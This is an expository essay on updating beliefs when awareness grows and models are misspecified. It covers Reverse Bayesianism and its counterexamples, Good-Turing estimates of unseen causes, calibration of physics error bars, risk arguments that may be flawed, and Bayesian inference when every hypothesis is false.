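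The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Because an event in this model is only a set of states, all claims that are true in every state are the same event. Someone who knows that it is either raining or not raining therefore knows every other claim that is true in every state, including those that mention replays. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) keeps the standard states and revises this premise. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead generalizes the model to include several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others, and an unaware agent reasons in one of the poorer ones. Most theories of awareness growth similarly give the agent one space before the new idea and another after it.

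### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for moving between the two spaces, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. Write P for the agent's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ for those afterwards. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that both had positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the engineer gives the replay a probability of 0.1, her old possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in their old ratio of 3 to 2. "Accurate" falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and "reads high" falls from 0.4 to 0.36. If she later ruled out the replay, she would conditionalize by dividing both numbers by 0.9, which would return them to 0.6 and 0.4.

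Karni and Vierø derived the rule from the assumption that if two bets differ only in what they pay on the old possibilities, becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change the agent's preference between them. Open-minded Bayesianism also keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses the same when it adds a new one.

The rule doesn't set the replay's probability at 0.1. The engineer could give the replay 0.001 or 0.9 and still keep the ratio at 3 to 2, but "accurate" would stay at about 0.6 in the first case and drop to 0.06 in the second. That makes a large difference to anyone deciding whether to trust the gauge. Nor does the rule determine how to divide an old possibility, such as "reads high", between a worn sensor and a bad calibration. Economists have found a further assumption, act independence, that fixes the rest of the distribution, but only once somebody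 supplies the probabilities of the new events.

### Cases in which the ratios should change

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, describes someone who is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed. The person thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then she becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose she gives "Stonehenge" a probability of 0.1.

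| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge | Tails (lion or Stonehenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| After, keeping heads to lion | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| After, keeping heads to tails | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep both ratios, which she can do only by giving Stonehenge a probability of zero. The bottom row is clearly the sensible one, because a different picture on the coin doesn't make tails more likely.

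Mahtani has a second case, in which keeping the ratios between the broader categories would be wrong. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You give "landlord" and "Bob" 0.5 each, and "a tenant" also 0.5, since Bob is the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. This time the middle row looks right, with the landlord and Bob at 0.45 each and "a tenant" at 0.55. The two cases have the same structure and starting numbers, so no rule that uses only these can give the right answer in both.

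Steele and Stefánsson's film-goer causes a different problem. She starts out thinking a thriller and a comedy equally probable. When it strikes her that the language might be easy or difficult, she also reflects that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose something easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Say she gives easy language 0.8, and gives a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her new probability for a thriller is

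0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

and a comedy has 0.38. The ratio has moved from 1 to about 1.6, although she has only split possibilities she already had.

A defender of the rule can say that the agent had reason to expect a thriller all along and has only corrected sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she already had most of what she needed, but they say she could not have reached the conclusion without the idea of difficulty. Another defence splits the episode into two steps, in which her awareness first grows with all ratios unchanged and she then changes her mind about thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc because nothing would prompt the second step.

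That seems a little harsh. People do change their minds just by thinking, and Mahtani mentions a philosopher who sees how three familiar claims are related and revises her confidence in them. But standard Bayesian theory has no rule for such changes, so the defence preserves the ratios by assigning the change in confidence to a step that the theory doesn't cover.

### Repairs to the rule

Steele and Stefánsson offer a restricted principle, which keeps the ratio of A's probability to B's the same if two conditions hold. The first is that the new possibilities are irrelevant to the comparison, meaning that either they exclude both A and B, or the ratio given the new possibilities is what it was before. The second is that A and B each keep their old probability on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. An early draft lacked the second condition, and Mahtani's coin was a counterexample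 to it. Heads and lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the draft's principle required the probabilities in the middle row of the table. In the bottom row, the probability of a lion given "heads or lion" is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, down from 0.5. The second condition fails, so the principle no longer applies to the coin. For Bob and the landlord, the same calculation gives 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and the ratio stays the same.

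This gets both cases right, but it has a drawback that Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge. The two conditions logically imply the conclusion, so the principle describes when ratios stay fixed and doesn't require anything of the agent. She also can't check the conditions until she has her new probabilities, which are what she wanted a rule for. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a general rule exists. Conditionalization holds fixed whatever the evidence doesn't directly affect, but they see no clear line between the beliefs that a new idea affects and those it doesn't.

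In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) thinks that Mahtani's cases show only that a step is missing. The agent should first revise her picture of the possibilities and settle which claims in the new picture continue which claims in the old one, and only then extend her probabilities, using a reformulated version of the ratio rule. In the coin case, "tails" and "lion" used to be two names for one possibility, and she now has to decide which of them continues it. If "tails" does, she gets the bottom row. In the flat case, "Bob" continues the old possibility, and she gets the middle row.

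Roussos leaves the choice to the agent but advises her to choose conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning that the discovery doesn't affect. This advice is plausible for the coin, since she gave tails a probability of one half because the coin is fair, and Stonehenge is irrelevant to that. It is less clear how the advice would help the film-goer, who easily recognizes "thriller" as the same claim before and after the discovery.

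Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't conscious of. On a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, you would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant. If Bob and his landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well, you would be astonished. If you already gave some probability to there being another tenant, ordinary conditionalization can explain both reactions. This is a convincing account of many everyday cases, though Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts. It also doesn't apply to the idealized engineer, because she has no opinions beyond the two rows of her table.

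A discovery can also rule out old possibilities while adding new ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, adapt the rule to such discoveries, using the example of an injured athlete considering a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month and will otherwise be ready next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he certainly won't compete next month and may never compete again.

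| If he takes the drug | If he doesn't | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competes next month | Competes next year | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competes next year | Competes next year | 0.5 | Positive |
| Never competes again | Competes next year | Not considered | Positive |

The original rule assumed that no old possibility would drop to zero probability. The revised rule keeps the ratios only among possibilities that have positive probability both before and after the discovery. In the athlete's case only one possibility qualifies, so there is no ratio to keep, and he may divide his confidence between the last two rows as he likes.

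Karni and colleagues compare this with a two-step procedure, in which the athlete first adds the new possibility and later conditionalizes on the drug's effects. Both can lead to the same final probabilities, but an athlete who has to decide after the first step and before the second might still take the drug. To test which description fits, they propose asking people for their odds immediately after a discovery and again after a delay.

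The 2013 theory also allows a probability to change in the other direction, from zero to positive. Karni and colleagues give the example of malaria, which people did not think they could catch from mosquitoes until somebody discovered the germs that mosquitoes carry. The ratio rule covers only possibilities that already had positive probability, so it doesn't determine how far to raise the probabilities of the others.

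Schipper questions why an agent should keep the ratios when the list of possibilities behind them has turned out to be defective. In his model, which adapts an idea of the economist Pietro Ortoleva, the agent has several priors and some confidence in each, and she acts on the one she is most confident in. When her awareness grows, she extends every prior by Reverse Bayesianism and again acts on the one she is most confident in.

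Suppose she has confidence 0.9 in a prior that gives some claim probability 1/2, and confidence 0.1 in a rival that gives it 2/3. She then thinks of a new distinction. The rule doesn't determine how to split the old possibilities, so there are many ways to extend each prior. She divides the 0.9 evenly among ten extensions of the first prior, giving each 0.09, and puts the whole 0.1 on a single extension of the rival. The rival's extension now has her highest confidence, so her probability for the claim rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though every extension preserves the probability ratios of the prior it extends.

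The example shows that a small doubt about a prior can be enough to displace it. The first prior stops being her favourite because she could extend it in more ways, not because the new distinction is evidence against it. The jump also depends on her acting on a single favourite. If she averaged the priors by confidence, the claim would have a probability of about 0.52 (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3) both before and after the new distinction came to mind. Schipper concedes that choosing a favourite gives the model "a non-Bayesian flavor".

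### The rule in the laboratory

In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people actually follow Reverse Bayesianism. They checked whether people kept the relative likelihoods they had already learned after an unforeseen event changed their picture of a situation. They found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. But when the whole regime might have changed, people eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one.

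*Reverse Bayesianism*, an earlier version of the study, reports two preregistered experiments. The participants also didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one, which supports Steele and Stefánsson's view that many agents have no catch-all in mind. The result on ratios gives some support to the rule as a description of simple cases, but it does not answer Mahtani or Steele and Stefánsson, who also expect ratios to stay the same when a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones.

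### Expecting to think of something new

Sometimes an agent does suspect that she has missed something. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Its proponents admit that most of the side effects are unknown, so a policy-maker can expect to learn of some that she can't yet name. Steele and Stefánsson accept a catch-all for such an agent, as long as it stands only for what she thinks she may be missing.

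They argue that she is under much tighter rational constraints than someone whom a new idea takes by surprise. Under their principle, Awareness Reflection, if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else will happen to her, her probability today for any claim must equal her expected probability afterwards. In their example, somebody deciding whether to go to the beach assigns probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather that she can't specify. She may think that, once she can specify it, she is equally likely to assign 0.6 to sun and 0.2 to cloud or 0.2 to sun and 0.6 to cloud. The average for each is 0.4, so she satisfies the principle. Yet she is certain to violate Reverse Bayesianism, because the ratio of her probability for sun to her probability for cloud will change from 1 to either 3 or 1/3.

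The informal argument is that she has no reason to distrust a future self who is just like her but aware of more. There is also a betting argument. Suppose she gives sun a probability of 0.4 today and is certain that she will give it 0.3 tomorrow. A bookmaker can charge her 0.4 today for a bet that pays 1 if it is sunny, buy it back tomorrow for 0.3, and keep the difference whatever the weather. If she thinks there is only an even chance that she will drop to 0.3, but still gives sun 0.4 conditional on dropping, the bookmaker can add side bets that guarantee a profit of 0.05 in every case.

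Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. Suppose an agent wants to go to the beach but predicts that she would rather stay at home once she could name the kind of weather she is missing. She should then be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home, even though this would stop her from acting on better information.

All this seems right, but Awareness Reflection is a looser constraint than it first appears. An agent who violates it can comply by changing either today's probability or her forecast, and the principle doesn't determine which. It also applies only if she can list the probabilities she might end up with and say how likely each is, which is hard when she can't name what she is going to discover. She must also already have a row for "something else", so the growth she expects is formally a refinement of that row. Awareness Reflection is then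 close to the rule that today's probability equals the expected posterior, which also holds for ordinary learning.

Becoming aware of a new possibility still differs from ordinary learning. When the engineer expects a new idea, Awareness Reflection fixes only the average of the probabilities she might move to. When she expects a reading from her gauge, conditionalization also fixes the posterior for each possible reading. Suppose she adds a row for "something else" and predicts that, once she can fill it in, her probability for "accurate" will be 0.3 or 0.78, with equal chances. Her probability today should be the average, 0.54. If the replay then comes to mind and she moves to 0.3, Awareness Reflection doesn't determine whether 0.78 would have been the better response.

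## How much probability to leave for the unforeseen

When the engineer adds a row for "something else" to her table, she has to give it a probability. Neither conditionalization nor the rules for growing awareness determine that probability, but she can sometimes estimate it by counting.

### Kinds seen only once

Suppose the engineer has reports on 100 gauge failures at plants like hers, each with a diagnosed cause. Some causes, such as a worn sensor, turn up many times, and 12 turn up exactly once. The chance that the next failure has a cause not yet in her file is about 12/100. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Geneticists face the same problem when they decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains.

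To see why the Good-Turing estimate works, add the next failure to the file and shuffle all 101 reports. A report's cause is missing from the other 100 exactly when it occurs once in the whole file. If the failures are independent draws from the same source, the newest report is as likely as any other to be one of these one-offs. The chance that it is one therefore equals the expected share of one-offs among the 101, and the share among the first 100 is a close substitute. In symbols, if cause j accounts for a fraction p_j of all failures, then after n reports

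expected probability of unseen causes = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ,

expected share of one-offs = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)ⁿ⁻¹.

The terms of the second sum are slightly larger, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's worst-case mean squared error as about 0.61/n. With 100 reports, that is a typical error of about 0.08.

An error of that size is much larger than a risk of one in a thousand. A cause behind one failure in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from the file, and if no cause in the file occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero. More data would help, but how much depends on the distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that the estimate converges about as fast as any could when the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law, with many rare kinds. *Concentration inequalities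 in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without some such assumption, no estimator can guarantee a small percentage error, even in very large samples.

The estimate also assumes a frame. It treats failures as independent and the frequencies of their causes as constant, so the engineer can't rely on it after the manufacturer changes the design. It also depends on how she sorts the failures. If she files each one under "electrical" or "mechanical", she will soon have no one-offs and an estimate of zero, whereas if she describes each in enough detail, all 100 are one-offs and the estimate is 1. Her file also contains only failures that somebody noticed, so it may omit a gauge that replayed old readings for a year without causing an accident.

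### How often error bars miss

Most frames have no record of similar cases sorted by cause. A cruder approach is to check how often people who stated their uncertainty had left something out. Physicists are good subjects because they have published error bars for a century, and later measurements show how accurate those error bars were.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2002), Henrion and Fischhoff compared old and new measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. They calculated the share of new results that fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This share would be 2 per cent if errors were normally distributed and the error bars were right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter, in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999), give the actual range as roughly 10 to 40 per cent. Robert Millikan's 1912 value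 for the charge of the electron, for instance, was three standard deviations off because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, a mistake that measuring more oil drops would not have exposed.

Bailey (2016) made a much larger comparison in *Not Normal*, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined standard uncertainty.

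| Field | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Properties of stable particles | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Large disagreements are far more common than they would be under a normal curve, and their frequency falls only slowly as their size increases. In nuclear physics, 0.9 per cent of pairs of measurements are more than 10 uncertainties apart. Bailey attributes much of this to mistakes and to influences nobody had thought of. For the first five years of LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody realized that current leaking from local electric railways was disturbing its magnets.

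An agent can allow for such errors by giving its likelihoods heavier tails, and Bailey's results support doing so. Heavier tails account for a reading that is much further off than the manufacturer states, but not for a replay, which presents an old reading as current even though it may have been perfectly accurate when it was taken.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model of overconfidence in which about a quarter of physical measurements miss by more than two stated standard deviations, compared with almost half of energy and population forecasts. Among nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand, the later ones were generally more accurate, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so misses relative to the stated uncertainty were as common as before. Weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and quickly find out whether each was right, are well calibrated.

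### Branches missing from a tree

People are poor at judging intuitively how much a list leaves out. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

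Those who saw the whole tree put about 8 failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given about 39 failures in total. The second group should therefore have put about 47 failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics did better, but with the shorter tree they still put only about 22 there, half as many as they should have.

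Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall: missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure what belongs under each heading (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree made it nearly complete (credibility). The original study also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two branches. An agent that copies human judgments about "something else" will probably also copy this sensitivity to layout.

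The engineer might multiply her first guess for "something else" by two or three. That would have been about right for the cars, but the experimenters could calculate the factor only because they had the whole tree.

### When the argument may be unsound

For a disaster that has never happened, there may be no record to count, only an argument that it is very improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

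P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The probability that the report is sound and disaster happens is just under one in a billion, and the probability that it is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The reader's total probability of disaster is therefore about a thousand times the report's. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report had been flawed.

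A more reassuring report would hardly change the reader's total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The total is still one in a million if that figure replaces one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain a mistake. Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, no more than 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* describes fallout over 7,000 square miles, which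 irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

On the usual account, the designers knew the relevant physics but left lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, out of their model of the reactions. In the explosion, fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fuels fusion. Reliable data were scarce at the time. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that a paper published on the day of the test estimated one route from lithium-7 to tritium at about a seventh of the modern value. The formula would have given the designers a reason to distrust their ceiling of 8 megatons, though it would not have led them to lithium-7.

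The formula requires a value for P(not A), and Ord and colleagues look for one in data on retracted scientific papers. One analysis, which adjusted for differences in scrutiny between journals, estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers should be retracted. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC near New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent.

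The RHIC analysis was flawed because it took the survival of the earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays as evidence of safety. If the earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still reassuring, at below one in a trillion per year.

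That makes P(X | not A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The catch-all's likelihood problem recurs here, because "the argument is flawed somehow" doesn't determine how probable a disaster is. If the reader of the safety report changes this number from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total probability of disaster drops to two in a billion. At one in ten, it rises to one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use. They put the burden of proof on those who want a low one, which seems right when the whole planet is at stake, but doesn't provide an estimate.

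One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. A reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the paper is wrong and safety reports should be taken at face value should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

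A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the remaining doubt. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments are rarely fully independent. Bailey found that physics measurements made close together in time agree better than those made further apart, which suggests shared expectations or shared methods. Henrion and Fischhoff mention a parameter that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements of it before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate ones since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

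### Which record to use

Each of these methods takes a rate of failure from other cases and applies it to the present one. The main objection is that the present case belongs to many classes with very different rates. For a published risk calculation, the rates Ord and colleagues give include a raw retraction rate of 0.0063 per cent, a rate of about 11 per cent for flawed statistical results in two leading journals, and errors in about 88 per cent of audited spreadsheets. If P(X | not A) is one in a thousand, the probability of disaster is about 1 in 16 million using the retraction rate and 1 in 9,000 using the rate for flawed statistical results.

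Choosing a narrower class doesn't always settle how much probability to leave for the unforeseen. Bailey found that large disagreements among six leading national laboratories were rare when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but common in their chemical analyses, such as those of mercury in salmon. Someone who knew only that a result came from one of these laboratories would have misjudged the chance of a large disagreement for one kind of measurement or the other. The engineer could likewise consult the record of her model of gauge, of digital instruments in general, or of everything she was once 90 per cent sure of, but the closest match usually has the fewest cases.

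Famous failures make an especially bad reference class. Plous recalls in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches before Challenger exploded on its twenty-fifth mission. On that estimate, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches was about 1 in 4,000. The case is good evidence against NASA's figure, but such cases can't show how often estimates fail, because writers choose them for their failed estimates.

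An agent can spread its confidence over several reference classes and average their rates, but it can only include classes it has thought of. All the records leave out errors that nobody found, and Bailey warns that measurements can all agree and all be somewhat wrong. A rate from past failures is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided that the class is a fair match.

Even an exact rate wouldn't identify what was missing. If the engineer knew that 12 per cent of gauge failures had causes new to her file, she would have a reason to install a second gauge, but no particular reason to compare the last digits of readings six hours apart. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that an inquiry into what could be wrong with a measurement is valuable even if it doesn't produce a number. Derbyshire and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create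 an Expectation for Surprises*, similarly want risk assessors to go beyond probabilities and expect surprises.

The size of the reserve matters more for some uses than for others. If somebody later names the right alternative, a small reserve mostly causes delay, as it did with Earman's shrinking reserve for new theories. But people who must decide whether to switch on a collider can't wait for more evidence, so their choice of which record to base the reserve on can settle the decision.

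## Learning when every hypothesis is false

An agent can reserve probability for the unforeseen and still never think of the right explanation. Meanwhile, it keeps updating the hypotheses it has on new evidence. Statisticians call a hypothesis space misspecified if it does not contain the process generating the data. The engineer's two-row table became misspecified when the gauge began to replay old readings.

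In applied statistics, it is normal for every hypothesis to be false. In a review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) says that the likelihood almost never represents exactly how the data arose. More data will weaken the influence of a poorly chosen prior but generally won't correct a wrong likelihood.

### Where the posterior goes

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent has only two hypotheses about the probability of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. The agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds on 0.6, because 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. One head and one tail together therefore multiply the odds by 8/7. After 50 of each, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or nearly 800 to 1, so the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the probability of heads is 0.6, when it is actually 0.5.

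The KL divergence predicts this figure. The fair coin's divergence is 0.0872 nats per toss from the 0.3 model and 0.0204 from the 0.6 model. If the odds start even, then after n tosses

expected log odds on 0.6 = n × [D(truth ‖ 0.3) − D(truth ‖ 0.6)],

which is 6.68 for n = 100. Chance matters a good deal at this stage. In about one run in seven the agent still favours 0.3 after 100 tosses. But the expected log odds grow in proportion to n and the chance variation only in proportion to its square root, so after 1,000 tosses the typical odds on 0.6 are about 10²⁹ to 1.

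In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended this to models with infinitely many parameters, under further conditions on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near the best hypotheses.

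Berk's theorem allows for ties, and the posterior need not settle among tied hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a fair coin and two equally wrong models, which put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. If the agent starts at even odds and 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds on 0.8 are 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. With 45 heads, the odds on 0.2 would be the same. After 100 tosses, the agent has a better than one in three chance of being at least that sure of one model or the other. If it goes on tossing, it will keep changing its mind, but will be nearly certain of one model or the other most of the time.

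The theorem also requires the divergences to be finite. If the only hypotheses are a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, seeing both a head and a tail eliminates both. Bayes' theorem then gives 0/0, and the agent has no posterior.

### What the agent still gets right

With the fair coin, an agent that ends up at 0.6 has found the best of its hypotheses, as measured by average log loss. The log loss on each toss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the result, so lower is better. The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence has the lowest average log loss on the list.

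The agent's own forecasts do nearly as well as the 0.6 model's from the start. Its prior gave that model a probability of 1/2, so the agent gives any sequence of tosses at least half the probability that the model does. The agent's total log loss is therefore at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) more than the model's, over any number of tosses and whatever the coin is really like. Grünwald and van Ommen trace a much more general version of this guarantee to the statistician Andrew Barron.

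The guarantee is only relative to the agent's own hypotheses. Before the first toss, the agent's forecast of heads was 0.45, the average of 0.3 and 0.6. By the end it is 0.60, and its KL divergence from the truth has risen from 0.005 to 0.020. Learning has made the forecasts worse because the initial mixture of the two false hypotheses was closer to the truth than either of them.

Its stated uncertainty is wrong too. It assigns a probability of about 95 per cent to getting between 570 and 630 heads in the next 1,000 tosses, but the number will almost certainly be near 500.

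The same thing happens with ordinary error bars. The bell-curve model from *The Bayesian Way* assumed that measurements have variance 1. Suppose the real variance is 4. With plenty of data the posterior still centres on the right mean, but its 95 per cent interval is half as wide as it should be, and in repeated samples it would contain the true mean about 67 per cent of the time. Jewson explains that when a model is correct, a Bayesian interval contains the true value at its stated rate in large samples. When the model is misspecified, the interval generally doesn't contain even the best available value at that rate.

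### A regression spoiled by easy data

Bayesian inference may not find the best hypothesis on the list in reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether it does on one of the most common tasks in statistics, predicting an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables plus noise.

In their simulations, the outcome depended on four variables, each with a weight of 0.1. The agent didn't know which variables mattered, and it considered models that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first 50. All the models assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, but half of the data points had noise with variance 1/20, and the other half had no noise, with every variable and the outcome exactly zero.

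The agent's list contained a model with the right four variables, the right weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the true average. Its predictions would have been the best possible by squared error, and its estimate of their average error would have been correct. It was also the model on the list closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

Ordinary Bayesian updating took a long time to find it. In averages over 30 runs, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables, and its squared error was about three times the best achievable until there were about 100 data points. Its predictions were also much less accurate than the posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but recovery took far longer with 100 variables to choose from than with 50. When the noise really was the same everywhere, Bayesian updating worked very well, and the extra variables made no visible difference.

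The noiseless points do damage even though they fit the right answer exactly. In the published version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) explain why with a simpler case, in which the true relationship is a flat line and the models are curves of increasing complexity. Many wiggly curves pass close to the noiseless points and diverge elsewhere. A mixture of these bad models therefore gives precise predictions near those points and vague ones everywhere else, which imitates the uneven noise in the data better than any single model on the list can.

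The mixture therefore has a lower log loss than the best single model, even though its average curve is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression and show that it is almost impossible if the true process is on the list. Barron's guarantee still holds, but a low log loss no longer implies a small squared error, because the formula connecting the two applies to single models, not to mixtures.

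They describe their set-up as "evilly chosen". Their experiments suggest that the failure would last for ever with unlimited variables, but they have not proved it. (Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved this for a more artificial problem.) The effect shrank, but did not go away, when the easy points had a little noise. It is less clear how often real data behave like this, though they cite work in which their remedy clearly outperformed ordinary Bayesian updating on several real data sets.

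### Updating without believing the list

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith named two situations a Bayesian agent might be in. In an M-closed setting, the agent assumes that one of the models on its list is true and only has to find out which. In an M-open setting, it uses the list while knowing that every model on it is wrong.

The M-open agent has a problem of interpretation before it has any data. If it knows that the coin's chance of heads is neither 0.3 nor 0.6, then "0.6 has probability 0.999" can't mean that 0.6 is almost certainly true. Jewson considers the clearest answer to be that of Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker, who in 2016 justified the posterior as the solution to a different problem. The agent chooses a set of weights q for its hypotheses H that makes the following sum as small as possible:

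Σ q(H) × [−ln P(E | H)] + D(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average log loss on the evidence E, and the second measures how far the weights have moved from the prior. By Bayes' theorem, the sum equals D(q ‖ posterior) − ln P(E). Since ln P(E) doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the ordinary posterior, the ordinary posterior minimizes the sum. No step requires any of the hypotheses to be true. The agent only has to accept that this sum is a good measure of what it wants.

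An agent with a different goal can replace the log loss with another loss. Its weights are then proportional to the prior times e^(−loss) and form a generalised posterior. Suppose the engineer estimates the typical pressure from readings of 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and, after an electrical fault, 25. With a bell curve of variance 1 and a nearly flat prior, her posterior centres on the mean, 9.0, which is about nine posterior standard deviations from the real pressure. If she instead uses the distance between estimate and reading as her loss, the weights peak at the middle reading, 5.0.

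Multiplying every loss by ten leaves the peak where it is but makes the weights much more concentrated, and the sum above doesn't determine which scale to use. Jewson therefore warns that the spread of a generalised posterior means little until someone has calibrated it.

A smaller change is to keep the log loss but reduce its influence. In a tempered posterior, the agent raises each likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' theorem. A rate of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a rate of 0 gives no learning. In the example with variance-4 measurements, a rate of 1/4 makes the error bars exactly right. In the curve-fitting version of the regression, Grünwald and van Ommen's method set the rate to about 0.4 after 100 data points and predicted well.

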